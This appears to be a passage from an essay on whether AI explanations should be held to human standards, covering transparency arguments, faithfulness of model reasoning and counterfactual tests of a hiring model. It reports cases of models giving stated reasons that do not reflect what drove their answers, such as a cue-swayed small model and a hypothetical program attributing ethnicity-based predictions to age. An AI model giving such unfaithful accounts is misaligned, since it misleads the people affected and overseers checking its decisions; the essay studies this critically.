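Judges, recruiters and doctors can often satisfy us with a few sentences of explanation, even though they may not know what caused their decisions. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that we shouldn't ask more of machines. They think automated decisions are held to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because people overestimate how transparent human decisions are.

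Zerilli and colleagues think software should explain its decisions as people do, by citing the considerations behind them, not its internal structure. In their example, Mary stays in on Saturday night because she is saving for a home, and nobody asks her to describe her neurons. The researchers support a right to an explanation, but they worry that demanding to inspect a system's internal structure could keep accurate systems out of fields such as medicine and law.

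Emma Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think we demand more explanation from algorithms than from people because we wrongly believe we understand how people decide. This mistake could be as good a reason to demand more from people as to demand less from algorithms. If the director's explanation is poor evidence of why she rejected Arya, a machine's explanation should have to be better than hers.

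The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended a double standard in 2022. They discuss the crash of a Lion Air Boeing 737 Max that killed 189 people. A faulty sensor gave the wrong angle for the plane, and an automatic system pushed the nose down in response. Engineers most needed to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor. Saying that the system "believed" the plane was climbing and acted on that belief leaves this out.

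Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that we can redesign software much more easily than a human brain, so we are more responsible for what it decides. They think we should therefore demand more transparency from it by default, though other considerations can outweigh this. They also argue that some systems have no reasons of the kind people give. For example, an image classifier's output might depend on a combination of pixel values that we wouldn't recognize as a reason.

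Zerilli and colleagues could fairly reply that crash investigators and rejected applicants need different explanations, but that doesn't show that giving reasons is enough for the applicant. Arya wants to know whether her sex made a difference. A list of respectable considerations may not tell her, and a diagram of the software may not either.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill is willing to grant that machines are as transparent as people, but objects that the hidden processes behind their decisions are different. Those processes evolved slowly in humans and are much the same in everyone, whereas in AI systems they change quickly and vary with the system's data and goals. An AI system may therefore discriminate in new ways while citing plausible reasons.

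Hill may overestimate how predictable people are. When researchers repeated the experiment on choosing a police chief, they found the opposite bias. But Hill's argument is still a reason to be more cautious about an unfamiliar machine than about a person, even if their explanations are equally good, because we know less about what else could have caused the machine's decision.

The same rules of evidence should apply to people and machines, but we can reasonably demand more checking when it is easy to do. A company can give a model a thousand altered CVs overnight, which it can't do with a director. It should therefore test the model more thoroughly, even if it has no reason to think the model's explanations are less accurate than the director's.

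### Do machines live up to their reasons?

In 2022, the philosopher Uwe Peters argued against treating human and AI explanations alike. People who give a reason often commit themselves to following it, and others may criticize them if they don't. Peters contrasts this with AI systems in which one program makes the decision and another explains it.

Suppose a program uses ethnicity to predict whether prisoners will reoffend, but a second program attributes those predictions to age. The second program can't change how the first one works, so its explanation will remain false until a programmer intervenes. A human official who wrongly cited age would be under some pressure to use age in future cases. Peters therefore thinks human explanations are sometimes more trustworthy than a program's, especially where colleagues check one another's decisions.

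People are seldom accused of acting inconsistently with their reasons, but this is weak evidence that they mostly live up to them, because colleagues may not see enough decisions to notice an inconsistency.

Current language models don't fit Peters's description very well. The same network produces both the decision and the reason, and a stated reason can affect what the model does next, as the remark about point A did in the geometry problem.

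A model's stated reasoning may have little effect on its answer if something else has already settled that answer. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 accounts of personal behaviour and asked it to judge whether the writer was in the wrong. Without a cue, it answered "not in the wrong" 37% of the time, and 58% of its responses contained at least one important step. With a cue suggesting that answer, it gave it 95% of the time, and only 15% of its responses contained an important step. These results come from one small model.

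Peters's description still fits better across separate conversations. The reason a model gave for rejecting Arya won't be in its context when it assesses the next applicant, unless someone stores that reason and supplies it again. A company could store such reasons and instruct the model to apply them consistently, but then the company would be enforcing the commitment.

Researchers could test whether giving a reason affects a model's later choices in the same conversation. They could have the model reject one candidate and explain why, then assess a second candidate who has the quality the first supposedly lacked. For comparison, they would repeat the test without asking for the explanation. If the model accepts the second candidate more often after explaining the first rejection, giving the reason has affected its later choice.

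Until there is good evidence of this, people should interpret a model's reasons carefully. Peters warns that we may trust machines more when they give reasons as people do, because we assume that the machines will also try to act in line with those reasons.

### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

*From Plausible to Actionable* proposes that we judge model explanations partly by whether they help people make better decisions and act on them. For example, a model could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor, or several models could give a committee competing arguments. Researchers would then measure whether people who saw the explanations decided more accurately or quickly than people who saw none. The paper doesn't report an experiment of this kind.

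It also keeps faithfulness as a goal, on the grounds that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. But it recommends evaluating a model's explanations as arguments rather than treating them as accounts of how the model decided. Whether this works depends on what people want to know.

If a model's output lists a patient's white blood cell count as evidence of an infection, the doctor can check the count and consider what else might explain it without knowing why the model suggested an infection. But suppose a bank's model refuses Maya a loan because of her postcode, and its explanation gives her low income as the reason. She could act on this false explanation by taking a second job, then apply again and still be refused.

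So usefulness is a good standard for an argument about the patient, but an explanation of the model's own decision also has to be faithful. In either case, researchers need to measure what happens when people act on the explanation. Hong and Roth's results suggest that asking people whether it helped isn't enough.

### Checks that do not depend on the speaker

The most direct way to check a stated reason is to alter the case and see whether the decision changes. This needs some care with language models, because they don't always repeat their answers, and *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that even removing a comma can affect the result. Deleting important words can also produce unnatural text, so it is safer to replace one realistic detail with another.

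Suppose a company submits each version of Arya's CV to its model 1,000 times, with these invented results.

| Version of the CV | Times the model accepts the candidate |
|---|---|
| Original | 300 |
| Different spacing | 320 |
| A man's name | 450 |
| Three more years of experience | 310 |

Changing the name has a much larger effect than changing the spacing, which suggests that the candidate's sex matters. The company should try other names too, because a name can also suggest age or background. The extra experience makes almost no difference, so if the model said it rejected Arya mainly for lack of experience, the company has good reason to doubt that explanation. But it should also change the name and the experience together, in case her sex alone kept the extra experience from helping.

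A company can't test a director this way, but her colleagues can look at her past choices. The most informative are those where her stated reason and the suspected cause point to different candidates. Suppose she always says she chooses on experience, but she chose the more experienced candidate in 11 out of 12 cases when that candidate was a man and in only 3 out of 12 when that candidate was a woman.

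Experience alone can't explain that pattern. The women may have differed from the men in some other relevant way, so the colleagues would need to compare the files. If they found no such difference, the pattern would be much better evidence of what caused the director's choices than hearing her cite experience 24 times, since she might have cited it whatever the cause was.

Records made before a decision help when people change their standards to suit the candidate they prefer, as in some of the hiring experiments. The director could write down in advance that experience counts twice as much as confidence, then score each candidate from 0 to 10 before choosing.

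| | Experience | Confidence | Total, with experience counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arya | 8 | 6 | 22 |
| Tim | 6 | 9 | 21 |

If she then chooses Tim and says that experience mattered most, her explanation conflicts with her own record. If she chooses Arya instead, the record supports her explanation but doesn't prove that she followed the rule. She might have preferred Arya for another reason and then found that the totals agreed.

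A model writes its chain of thought before it decides but after it reads about the candidates, so it can still adapt its criteria to them. A company could instead have the model propose a scoring rule before it sees any applications, then use a simple program to add up the scores and choose the winner. The rule would then be a true cause of the decision, because the program applied it.

This wouldn't guarantee that the scores themselves were fair. If the model rated the same interview answers as more confident when they came from a man, the program would carry that bias into the total. The company could test for this by giving the model Arya's answers under a man's name and checking whether the confidence score went up.
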